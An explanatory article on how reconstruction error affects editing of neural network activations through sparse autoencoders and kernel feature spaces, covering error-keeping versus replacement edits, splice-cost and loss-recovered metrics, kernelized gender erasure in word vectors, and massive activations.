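# What reconstruction error costs when models are edited through learned representations

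## How a model is edited through learned features, and where error enters

Feature-level editing changes what a neural network does without retraining it. A researcher takes the numbers from partway through the network's computation, translates them into more readable quantities called features, changes one or a few of those, and translates the result back so that the network can continue. People use the method to find out what a feature does, and sometimes to steer a model toward or away from some behavior. The translation back is almost never exact. Losing information this way can make the model perform worse in ways unrelated to the edit, and the lost information can include some of what the researcher wanted to change.

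### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers per token, called the activation and written h. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that sum. A researcher who overwrites h at one layer therefore changes the input to every later layer. Vision transformers work the same way, with image patches in place of tokens.

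A single neuron is a poor target for editing because it usually responds to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so silencing it disturbs all four. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons) and letting these directions overlap a little. If that is right, editors should target directions instead of neurons, and they first have to find those directions.

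Some evidence suggests that the learned directions differ from individual neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, and compared a random sample of them with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### The autoencoder and its error term

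The most common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder E turns an activation into feature values z, and its decoder D turns feature values back into an activation:

z = E(h) = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

D(z) = W z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction belonging to one feature, the matching entry of z gives the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a constant offset. There are many more features than there are coordinates in h, but only a few should be active at once. Training enforces this by minimizing

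‖h − D(z)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where the first term penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the second term and simply kept the k largest features at each token, setting the rest to zero. Under either scheme, the sparsity that makes the features readable costs accuracy. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues had between 1 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. That leaves room for a lot to be missing.

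The missing part is the error term:

e = h − D(z)

By definition, h = D(z) + e. The error term e is different from the residual stream, although several papers call it the "residual".

The three-number activation h = (3.4, 4, 1) is enough to follow everything that comes later. Suppose the encoder computes two features by subtracting 0.4 from each of the first two coordinates, setting any negative result to zero, and ignores the third coordinate. The decoder writes the two features back into the first two coordinates and puts a zero in the third. Then z = (3, 3.6), the reconstruction is D(z) = (3, 3.6, 0), and the error is e = (0.4, 0.4, 1). The squared length of e is 1.32, about 4.6% of the squared length of h, which is 28.56.

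Both kinds of loss in this toy example also occur in practice. The penalty on feature activity pushes encoders to set active features too low, a bias known as shrinkage, which Templeton and colleagues list among the limitations of their autoencoders. The ignored third coordinate corresponds to a concept for which the autoencoder has no feature. Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries probably had orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet has.

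### Two ways to write the edit back

Suppose the second feature represents something a researcher wants to remove. The researcher sets it to zero, which gives the edited features z′ = (3, 0), and now has to supply the network with an activation.

The replacement edit passes on only the decoded features, D(z′) = (3, 0, 0). It removes the second coordinate completely. It also removes the third, which had no part in the edit, and reduces the first from 3.4 to 3.

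The error-keeping edit adds the original error term back, which gives D(z′) + e = (3.4, 0.4, 1). The first and third coordinates keep their original values, but 0.4 of the target remains.

The relation between the two takes two lines of algebra. Substituting e = h − D(z) into the error-keeping edit gives

D(z′) + e = h + D(z′) − D(z) = h + W(z′ − z)

The last step uses the linear decoder, whose offset b drops out of the difference. So the error term has no influence on how far the edit moves the activation or in which direction. It stays in the activation that the edit starts from. If nobody changes any feature, z′ equals z and the formula returns h untouched. The replacement edit is this same activation with the error term taken away:

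D(z′) = [h + W(z′ − z)] − e

In the example, (3.4, 0.4, 1) minus (0.4, 0.4, 1) is (3, 0, 0). A replacement edit always makes the change the researcher chose and also deletes everything the autoencoder failed to capture.

Edits that keep the reconstruction error are common for this reason. Templeton and colleagues kept the error when they steered Sonnet in 2024, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) follows the same procedure, computing the error term before changing any feature. Gu, Beattie and colleagues, who edit image models in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), call the replacement edit naive because reconstruction error can enter every dimension and mix with the intended change.

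Under this rule, the encoder's mistake about the target remains after the edit, which is easy to overlook because the error term cancels from the formula. The second coordinate was 4 and the encoder put the feature at 3.6, so zeroing the feature subtracts only 3.6. The remaining 0.4 is in e, and the researcher adds it back along with everything worth keeping, because nothing in e distinguishes the two. Other translations, including kernel feature maps and transcoders that replace a whole layer, also leave a remainder, though not always in a form that a researcher can add back so simply.

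### What an unedited reconstruction is for

Write f(h) for whatever the network goes on to do with the activation h. The total effect of a replacement edit splits into two parts:

f(D(z′)) − f(h) = [f(D(z′)) − f(D(z))] + [f(D(z)) − f(h)]

The second bracket is the effect of encoding and decoding without an edit. Measuring it takes one additional run, and without that run nobody can tell how much of a change in behavior is due to the feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measures the effect of deleting or boosting a feature against a baseline of the model running on unedited reconstructions, rather than the original model.

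In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At layer 16 the reconstructions explained 99.9% of the variance, but when the researchers fed them to the model with no feature changed, success on simulated tasks fell from 68% to 0%. Without this control, someone who zeroed a feature at that layer and replaced the model's activations with the edited reconstruction could have mistaken the effect of reconstruction error for evidence that the feature was essential to grasping.

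OpenVLA represents each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors at early layers shift the chosen bins and that these shifts compound as the robot moves. Failed runs typically ended with the robot standing nearly still. A second robot model, π0.5, which produces continuous movements, kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tried. The size of the second bracket therefore depends heavily on the network, and a researcher has to measure it for each one.

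Subtracting the control only partly corrects for reconstruction error. The first bracket describes what the edit does to a network already running on D(z), which may differ from what it would do to the network running on h. Suppose a later layer in the toy example multiplies the second coordinate by the third. The original activation gives 4 × 1 = 4. The unedited reconstruction gives 3.6 × 0 = 0, and the replacement edit also gives 0, so the controlled comparison shows no effect. The error-keeping edit, however, takes the product from 4 to 0.4. The controlled comparison misses this large effect because the reconstruction lost the third coordinate. The problem is more extreme with OpenVLA at layer 16, where the robot already fails every task before the edit, so the edit can't lower its success rate any further.

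### Measuring what goes missing

The simplest measure looks only at the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean h̄:

FVU = E‖h − D(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E in front of a norm means an average over many activations. The 4.6% in the example is a cruder measure than FVU because it covers only one vector and doesn't subtract the mean. Many papers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − FVU.

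FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may be quite different from how much the network's computation depends on it. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in the middle layers of many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, so a single direction carries a share w₁ of between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so the overall FVU is roughly (1 − w₁) times the FVU of the remaining directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, which is about 890 times the overall FVU.

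Even without such an outlier, a good FVU does not guarantee that the model behaves well. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how many features could be active in autoencoders for the Qwen3 models. Allowing more active features generally improved the models' predictions but hardly changed the variance explained.

That second quantity is the splice cost, the rise in a language model's prediction loss when unedited reconstructions replace the activations. Prediction loss (cross-entropy) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Splice cost measures damage to the model's own task, next-token prediction, but it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Because it is an average, improvements on some tokens can offset harm on others.

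KL divergence catches some of what the splice cost misses, because it compares the whole distribution over next tokens. For an original distribution p and a spliced distribution q, it is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the first is correct. If the original model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the splice cost is zero but the KL divergence is about 0.42. Neither number measures what happens over many steps, when a model builds on its own earlier outputs, which is where OpenVLA failed.

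Papers often turn splice cost into a percentage called loss recovered. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as

1 − (L_splice − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss after setting the activation to zero. An autoencoder that always outputs zero scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The weakness lies in the denominator. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks a language model so thoroughly that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. Gao and colleagues put an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 and got a score of 98.2%. The same spliced model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The second figure seems much the more informative one for anybody who intends to use a replacement edit. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for autoencoders, treats the trade-off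 between sparsity and this kind of fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging them.

All of these measures apply to unedited reconstructions. In the round-trip check, the researcher encodes the edited activation again and sees whether the features have the values they were set to. For the example, where the intended features are (3, 0), the check gives the following result.

| | Activation | Features after encoding it again |
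|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.4, 4, 1) | (3, 3.6) |
| Unedited reconstruction | (3, 3.6, 0) | (2.6, 3.2) |
| Replacement edit | (3, 0, 0) | (2.6, 0) |
| Error-keeping edit | (3.4, 0.4, 1) | (3, 0) |

The replacement edit fails the check on the first feature, which the edit did not target, because the encoder subtracts its 0.4 a second time. The error-keeping edit passes perfectly even though 0.4 of the target remains in the activation, because that remainder lies exactly at the encoder's cutoff and so encodes to zero. If an input never contained the concept, its second coordinate is 0 before and after the edit. If it did contain the concept, the coordinate ends up at 0.4, whether it started at 4 or at 2. That coordinate therefore no longer shows how strongly the concept was present, but it still shows whether the concept was present, and a later layer with a lower cutoff could act on that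 information.

### Four ways an edit can fail

Collateral damage is a change in behavior that the researcher did not intend. The lost third coordinate is the clearest example, and splice cost and the unedited control run are meant to detect it. Keeping the error term prevents this kind of damage, but not all collateral damage. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that removing one learned feature can raise perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 17%. The autoencoder had happened to split the dominant direction among several features. Each feature also pointed partly in other directions, and these stray parts cancelled one another until one feature was removed. When Delisle and Tan deleted only the stray part and left the dominant direction intact, they reproduced between 88% and 100% of the average damage in the four models they tested. They measured this inside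 the reconstruction, but an edit that keeps the error term moves the activation by the same vector, so it should introduce the same stray change.

An edit can also leave in place some of what it was supposed to remove. The best demonstration comes from a related technique, linear probing, which trains a simple classifier to predict a property from activations. A common experiment deletes the direction the probe uses and tests whether the model gets worse at its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) did this in small sequence models and then trained a new probe on the altered activations. Probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion in one model, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. This can happen when a network stores the same information more than once. If it stores a value y twice, as (y, y), deleting the first copy disables the old probe, but a new one learns to use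 the second.

The round-trip check has the same limitation because it uses the encoder that defined the edit. A newly trained probe is a better test, although a linear one will miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. Testing with new probes can also overturn conclusions. Jiang went on to delete directions one after another until no linear probe did better than chance, and found that most of the task performance depended on representations that had looked irrelevant. In two pretrained models, deleting all of these directions reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03.

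An edit can do exactly what the researcher asked and still produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes, in which case the network's later behavior may reveal little about the feature. This is a concern for steering because Templeton and colleagues typically had to set features outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features usually fire together, while they were moving only one. Their usual settings ran from −10 to 10 times a feature's observed maximum, and the encoder cannot output the negative values. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down into nonsense, such as repeating one token indefinitely. That collapse is easy to spot, but milder distortion is harder to tell apart from a genuine effect. A good FVU or splice cost doesn't rule it out, since both describe unedited activations. Comparing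 the edit with a random change of the same size at least shows how much disruption any change that large would cause.

Finally, the feature's label may be wrong. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and those inputs tend to share more than one property. Gu and colleagues show pairs of features that respond to nearly the same regions of nearly the same images, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. Handling the error term carefully does not fix this problem, because an edit can be complete and harmless and still target the wrong property. The result can also look just like an incomplete edit, since the model may still recognize stripes after the researcher deletes the "stripes" feature.

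Error can also enter when the autoencoder has learned the right direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines autoencoders in a setting where the true features are known, and points out that a decoder direction can match a true feature even if the encoder never activates it when that feature is present. In one of the paper's test models, the best-matching direction pointed the opposite way from the true feature, with a weight of −0.82. The code was written for a positive match, so it pushed the activation the wrong way, into a region where a ReLU set it to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0.0, when it should have been positive.

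## Removing gender from word vectors through a kernel space

A sparse autoencoder has a decoder, so a researcher who edits its features can always convert them back into an activation for the network. Kernel methods, an older family of techniques, offer a much larger feature space but no decoder. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word vectors in such a space and had to train a separate network to map the result back to the original space.

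Ravfogel and colleagues were working on concept erasure, which means changing vectors so that no classifier can predict a chosen attribute from them, while keeping the other information. An employer might want this for software that screens job applicants. Earlier methods found one direction that predicts gender and deleted it. Linear classifiers, which only take a weighted sum of the coordinates, can then no longer predict gender, but classifiers with curved boundaries often still can. The researchers tested whether some kernel would flatten all those curved boundaries at once, so that deleting a single direction in its feature space would be enough.

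### Kernels and the pre-image problem

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two vectors and equals a dot product after some feature map Φ:

κ(x, y) = Φ(x) · Φ(y)

The feature map Φ typically adds products and powers of the original coordinates, so a flat boundary in feature space can be curved in the original space. An algorithm that needs only dot products can use the kernel κ without computing Φ, which has infinitely many coordinates for some kernels.

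An example with a single number shows how it works. Let κ(x, y) = (xy + 1)². Multiplying out gives x²y² + 2xy + 1, which is the dot product of two vectors of the form

Φ(x) = (x², √2·x, 1)

Suppose words with some property sit at x = 1 and x = −1, and words without it sit at x = 0. No single threshold on x separates the two groups, but a threshold on x² does. A researcher erases the property by setting the first feature, x², to zero, which changes the features of the word at x = 1 from (1, 1.41, 1) to (0, 1.41, 1).

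The researcher now needs a number with those features, but none exists, because the first feature is zero only at x = 0 and the second is 1.41 only at x = 1. The features of real numbers trace a curve through three-dimensional space, and the edited point is no longer on it. This is the pre-image problem, which Ravfogel and colleagues trace to work by Mika and colleagues in 1998 on removing noise with kernels. The closest point on the curve belongs to x ≈ 0.68, with features (0.47, 0.96, 1). Almost half of the target remains, and the second feature, which the edit was supposed to preserve, has lost a third of its value. With other kernels, the problem is too many pre-images. For example, the only feature of κ(x, y) = (xy)² is x², which is the same for 1 and −1.

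Autoencoders have a version of this problem too, but it shows up only in a round-trip check.

### Finding the edit and carrying it back

The main experiments used GloVe vectors, which describe each word with 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Any damage from an edit has to be measured on the vectors themselves, because they don't come from inside a running network and there is no later computation to disturb. Ravfogel and colleagues projected the vocabulary onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" and labeled the 7,500 words at each end as male-biased or female-biased. Before any edit, every classifier they tested predicted these labels with more than 99% accuracy. A linear classifier was almost guaranteed to do so, because the labels came from a single direction.

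Solving the exact kernel version takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of training words, which limits it to a few hundred words. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore used the Nyström approximation, which compares each word with a fixed set of reference words, called landmarks, and turns the similarities into features whose dot products approximate the kernel. They used 1,024 landmarks, so each word x became a vector Φ̃(x) of 1,024 features. Any part of the kernel that these features don't capture is lost before the edit is made.

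A minimax game then finds the direction to delete:

min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ · PΦ̃(xₙ))

Here yₙ is the label of word n, θ holds the weights of a linear classifier, ℓ is the classifier's loss, and P is a projection that deletes one direction. Training alternates between adjusting θ to lower the loss and adjusting P to raise it. After training, a new linear classifier fitted to the projected features was 50.59% accurate. Always choosing the more common label would have been 50.58% accurate, so the erasure worked in kernel space.

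To get back to 300 numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network g that takes the original vector directly to an edited one. Its loss has two terms:

‖PΦ̃(x) − Φ̃(g(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ̃(g(x))‖²

The first term is small when the edited vector has the features that the projection produced. The second penalizes anything the edited vector still has along the deleted direction. These overlap more than they seem to. PΦ̃(x) has nothing along the deleted direction, so the first term splits into two parts and the total becomes

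‖P[Φ̃(x) − Φ̃(g(x))]‖² + 2‖(I − P)Φ̃(g(x))‖²

Training balances damage to the other features against incomplete removal, which it counts twice. In the one-number example, this moves the best answer from 0.68 to 0.59. The target feature falls further, to 0.35, and the second feature also loses more.

The network also has a skip connection, which adds the input to the output of the trained part m, so that g(x) = x + m(x) and m only has to learn what to remove. Ravfogel and colleagues chose this design because they assumed that gender is a small part of what a word vector encodes, and a network without the skip connection would have to learn to generate entire plausible vectors. The design resembles the later error-keeping edit because, where m outputs zero, the original vector passes through unchanged, including whatever the 1,024 features failed to capture. The loss compares only the features,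 not the 300 original numbers, so without the skip connection nothing in the training would have preserved what the features missed.

### What survived the edit

The edit preserved most of the other information. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs with human similarity ratings, the correlation between the vectors and the ratings was 0.400 before the edit and between 0.387 and 0.396 after it, depending on the kernel. The nearest neighbors of "boat" were still "cruise", "ship" and "fishing". In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues edited the activations that BERT, an early transformer, used to represent short biographies. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 76.93% to 74.19%. They did not report how well gender could still be predicted from the edited activations, so it is hard to say how much gender information the edit removed in exchange for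 the 2.7-point drop.

They did report it for the GloVe vectors, and a lot of gender information had survived there as well. They first tried to recover gender from the edited vectors with a classifier that used the same kernel and settings as the edit. Its average accuracy was 49% for the sigmoid kernel, 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels. The results for individual settings show that these averages combine cases where the edit succeeded completely with cases where it failed almost completely. The parameter γ controls how sharply the kernel distinguishes between vectors, and the ranges cover different values of a polynomial kernel's constant α.

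| Kernel | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.10 | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 2: (γx·y + α)² | 49% | 49% | 54–56% | not tried |
| Polynomial, degree 3: (γx·y + α)³ | 49% | 53–72% | 88–93% | not tried |
| Gaussian: exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) | not tried | 49% | 68% | 89% |
| Laplace: exp(−γ‖x − y‖₁) | not tried | 62% | 77% | 88% |

The matching classifier recovers more gender information as the kernel gets sharper. Most of the settings that look successful use the least sharp kernels, which are closest to linear.

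Other classifiers recovered gender even more accurately. A neural network with one small hidden layer reached 97% accuracy whichever kernel the edit had used, and a polynomial classifier with different settings from those used in the edit reached 98%. Ravfogel and colleagues also ran the procedure with a linear kernel, which amounts to the older method of deleting one direction from the word vectors themselves. After that edit, the polynomial, Gaussian, Laplace and neural-network classifiers recovered gender with 98%, 96%, 93% and 97% accuracy. These results are practically the same as for the nonlinear kernels, so the kernel space gave essentially no extra protection against these classifiers.

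The edit did weaken gender associations on one standard test, which measures whether male first names lie closer than female ones to scientific terms, relative to artistic terms. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74, and the linear kernel again did as well as the others. It is reasonable to call the edit a partial success at reducing such associations, even though it failed to hide gender from a classifier.

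### What the inverse explains and what the kernel explains

The obvious suspect is the trip back, since gender was at chance before it and often well above chance after it. Ravfogel and colleagues measured its accuracy with the relative pre-image error,

‖PΦ̃(x) − Φ̃(g(x))‖² / ‖PΦ̃(x)‖²

which averaged 1.81% and ranged from 0.45% to 7.94%. That sounds negligible, but it is a ratio of squared lengths. In terms of length, the typical miss is the square root, about 13%.

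Even 13% may understate the problem, because much of a feature vector's length can come from a component that is the same for every word. For the degree-2 polynomial kernel with γ = 0.05 and α = 1, the squared length of Φ(x) is (0.05 + 1)² = 1.1025, since the GloVe vectors have length 1. The constant term contributes 1 of that, or about 91%. An error of 1.81% would be about a fifth of what remains. Delisle and Tan's dominant directions similarly inflate the variance an autoencoder explains. The gender direction is only one of 1,024, so an error that is small on average could easily contain all of it.

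The 88–93% failures may also have a second cause. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from the approximate kernel features, but tried to recover it from the edited vectors with classifiers that used the exact kernel. The edit didn't target gender information outside the 1,024 features, so the exact kernel could pick it up even if g had matched the projected features perfectly. Computing the approximate features of the edited vectors and training the original linear classifier on those would separate the two causes. Until someone does this, the inverse is a plausible but not established explanation for the failures.

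The scores of 49% are also ambiguous. They are the same in every run, as one would expect if the classifier gave every word the same answer. The information may be gone, or the classifier may be too weak to use what is left. For the Gaussian kernel at γ = 0.10, the classifier was too weak, because a Gaussian classifier with γ = 0.3 recovered gender from the same edited vectors with 96% accuracy. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports a similar problem. Neural networks scored at chance on one set of erased vectors, while a sharp Gaussian classifier reached about 80%. After the number of dimensions was reduced, the networks did about as well as the Gaussian classifier, which showed that the information was still there and the networks had failed to train.

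A better inverse alone would not fix the failure against other classifiers. In the one-number example, suppose that the edited points had perfect pre-images, or that a classifier could use the edited features directly. The words at 1, 0 and −1 now have second features of 1.41, 0 and −1.41. With equal numbers of words at 1 and −1, logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, fits a slope of zero and cannot separate the groups. But a classifier that squares the second feature separates them perfectly.

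Akbari and colleagues argue more generally that deleting directions in a kernel's feature space protects against linear classifiers in that space, but not against classifiers that use nonlinear patterns in the same features. The deletion would guarantee independence only if the feature map happened to make the data roughly Gaussian, because jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The linear-kernel results fit this account. A linear kernel's feature map leaves the vector unchanged, so an exact pre-image always exists. After the edit, linear classifiers scored only 54%, but the polynomial, Gaussian, Laplace and neural-network classifiers still scored 93% or more. The training of g also allows it to be invertible, in which case it would destroy no information.

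### How much erasure has to cost

Ravfogel and colleagues' method preserved nearly all the information in the word vectors, including gender. Later methods tried to prevent any classifier from recovering gender, but most of them lost much more of the other information.

In principle the price could be tiny. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on what can survive. Let X be the original representation, A the concept, and Z an erased representation that carries no information about A. Then

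I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the mutual information, or how many bits of information Z contains about X. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The paper assumes that no representation belongs to two concept groups, so X determines A and the right side equals H(X) − H(A). For a binary attribute with equally sized groups, the unavoidable loss is one bit.

The bound holds whether or not Z lies in the original space, and it may be unattainable for some data. It also counts bits regardless of their usefulness. For example, if there are 15,000 equally likely words, half male-biased and half female-biased, pairing each male-biased word with a female-biased one and giving both the same output erases gender perfectly and loses exactly one bit. This is true even if the pairs are random, in which case the output would be useless for determining what the words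 mean.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) avoided the pre-image problem by editing the vectors in their original space. It trained a projection to bring the gender groups' distributions together, using kernels only to measure how far apart they were. But a projection can remove a nonlinear pattern only by deleting the dimensions that carry it, and this meant deleting many dimensions. On BERT vectors, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions reduced accuracy at predicting gender to 55.9%, where chance was 53.5%, but accuracy at predicting profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. On GloVe vectors, keeping 125 of 300 dimensions reduced the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.70 to 0.64.

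Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to minimize a kernel measure of dependence between its output and the attribute. With a suitable kernel, this measure is zero only when the two are independent, so reaching zero would prevent any classifier from predicting the attribute better than chance, not just linear classifiers in one feature space. Each round re-expresses the output in new coordinates and passes it to another encoder, and no step maps the result back to the original space. One can train a new classifier on the result, but a network that expects the original activations cannot use it.

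Erasing an attribute reduces task accuracy much more when the attribute and the task are closely linked. Akbari and colleagues erased race, as inferred from dialect in their dataset, from representations of tweets. When dialect was unrelated to sentiment in the data, reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.38% to 74.53%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same degree of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.37% to 57.82%.

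Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, got much closer to cheap erasure with a modified autoencoder. Its encoder E produces a code of 512 numbers, and its decoder D receives both the code and the true value c of the concept. Training minimizes

‖x − D(E(x), c)‖² + λ · (dependence between E(x) and c)

The decoder receives gender as a separate input, so the code only needs to contain the other information required to rebuild x. The code is the erased representation, so this method also doesn't produce an erased vector in the original space. The table compares results on BERT vectors of biographies.

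| Method | Where the erased vector lies | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions kept | Original space | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Akbari and colleagues, without profession labels | New space | about 56% | about 56% |
| Akbari and colleagues, with profession labels | New space | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | New space | about 56% | about 74% |

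The last three rows come from experiments by Simai and colleagues. The first comes from a separate study that used a different and probably weaker test classifier, so its gender figure may slightly overstate how much gender information was removed. Simai and colleagues did not achieve perfect erasure either. On two datasets of tweets, a statistical test detected no dependence between the code and race in samples of 1,000, but it did in about half of the trials with samples of 5,000.

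### Returning to the original space in 2026

Simai and colleagues' decoder does map back to the original space, and they used it for steering. Decoding E(h) with a different concept value c′ gives D(E(h), c′), an activation with the same content but, for example, the other gender. On BERT vectors, reconstruction seemed to lose very little. After encoding and decoding with the concept unchanged, a newly trained classifier predicted profession with 80.06% accuracy, compared with 80.53% on the original vectors.

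Reconstruction error did far more damage in text generation. Simai and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, less toxic by editing its final-layer activation at every token. With the replacement edit, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807, and the model no longer produced usable text. Encoding and decoding the activations without any edit degraded the output in the same way, so the cause was reconstruction error, not the steering. The BERT test used a newly trained classifier, which can adapt to a distortion that is consistent across its training data, but Qwen's last layer was fixed, and each bad token became part of the input for the next. An autoencoder with a code four times as large, trained on more token positions, reduced perplexity to 10.9, still about three times the original.

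They got around the problem with an error-keeping edit:

h′ = h + β[D(E(h), c′) − D(E(h), c)]

At β = 1 this is the same edit as for a sparse autoencoder, although this decoder is nonlinear. Perplexity was 3.81, and the average toxicity of the generated text fell from 0.163 to 0.074. In a similar experiment on changing gender in Llama-2-7B, the replacement edit raised perplexity from 2.28 to 8.97, and the error-keeping edit raised it only to 2.46.

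The error-keeping edit was also less thorough. Simai and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on unedited Qwen activations and applied it to edited ones. It labeled 93% of the toxic activations as non-toxic after the replacement edit, but only 71% after the error-keeping edit at β = 1. Doubling β raised this to 97%, but lowered the score of a classifier for the prompt's topic to 40%, from 52% on unedited activations and 48% at β = 1. A toxicity classifier newly trained on activations from the replacement edit still reached 77% accuracy, compared with 87% on unedited activations. Some of this remaining accuracy can't be removed without destroying content, because the topic alone predicts toxicity with 71% accuracy. Simai and colleagues did not report the same test for the error-keeping edit, which might well leave more toxicity information because it restores the error term.

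## Replacing a language model's activations with autoencoder reconstructions

Simai and colleagues' first autoencoder made Qwen's text unusable before they had edited anything. Sparse autoencoders usually do less damage. Researchers measure the damage with a splice experiment, in which they replace one layer's activations with unedited reconstructions while the model processes ordinary text and record the rise in prediction loss.

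The loss is in nats because its formula uses natural logarithms. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so a splice that raises the loss by c nats multiplies perplexity by e^c, whatever the original loss. An increase of 0.0805 nats, for example, raises perplexity by about 8%.

### Early results and the compute measure

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with autoencoder reconstructions. Perplexity rose from 25 to 40, raising the loss by 0.47 nats per token. They concluded that their autoencoders did not capture all the information in the layer, and suggested training future ones to preserve the model's outputs instead of its activations.

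A year later, Gao and colleagues reported a loss recovered of 98.2% for GPT-4 but a compute equivalent of only 10%. Both figures describe the same increase in loss from splicing in the reconstructions. The compute figure looks much worse because language models need many times more compute for a small improvement in loss, so a model trained with far less compute has only slightly higher loss.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that zeroing the activation raises the loss by 11 nats, and that training with ten times more compute lowers it by 0.2 nats. If replacing the activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2 nats, the autoencoder recovers 1 − 0.2/11 = 98.2% of the loss, but the model's loss is the same as if it had been trained with a tenth of the compute.

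The compute measure is harder to use because it requires a series of models that differ in size but share a design and training setup. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, but outside researchers usually don't. The measure also doesn't show whether the spliced model has the same abilities as the smaller one, since two models with the same average loss can make quite different mistakes.

### Massive activations

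Splicing in reconstructions degrades a language model partly because of massive activations, the enormous values that dominate the activation variance in many models. Early feed-forward layers write them at a few tokens, often including the first, and later attention heads use those tokens as "attention sinks". A head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens it can attend to, and the usual explanation is that a sink lets it put that attention somewhere harmless when nothing else is relevant.

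Massive activations largely determine the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, and the model's performance depends on it. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 coordinate of every activation at its average, Qwen-2.5-7B's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. Fixing the coordinate along a random direction instead added less than 0.01 nats.

An autoencoder therefore has to reproduce PC1, and common training methods can lead it to use more features than it needs. Training penalizes squared error, so at a token with a massive activation, PC1 outweighs everything else. One feature pointing along PC1 would be enough to reproduce it. But Delisle and Tan's autoencoders keep the 64 largest features at each token and don't penalize their size, so a combination of features tilted away from PC1 works just as well. Suppose PC1 is the first of two coordinates and the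 activation is (1200, 0). Features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 1,000, add up to exactly (1200, 0).

There are infinitely many such combinations, and each training run produces a different one. Of the 50 features whose removal hurt GPT-2 most, about 47 had no match in a second run. A penalty on feature strength favors an aligned feature. In the example, the aligned feature needs a strength of 1,200, while the tilted pair needs 2,000 in total. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features with a match in a second run rose from 6% to 95%.

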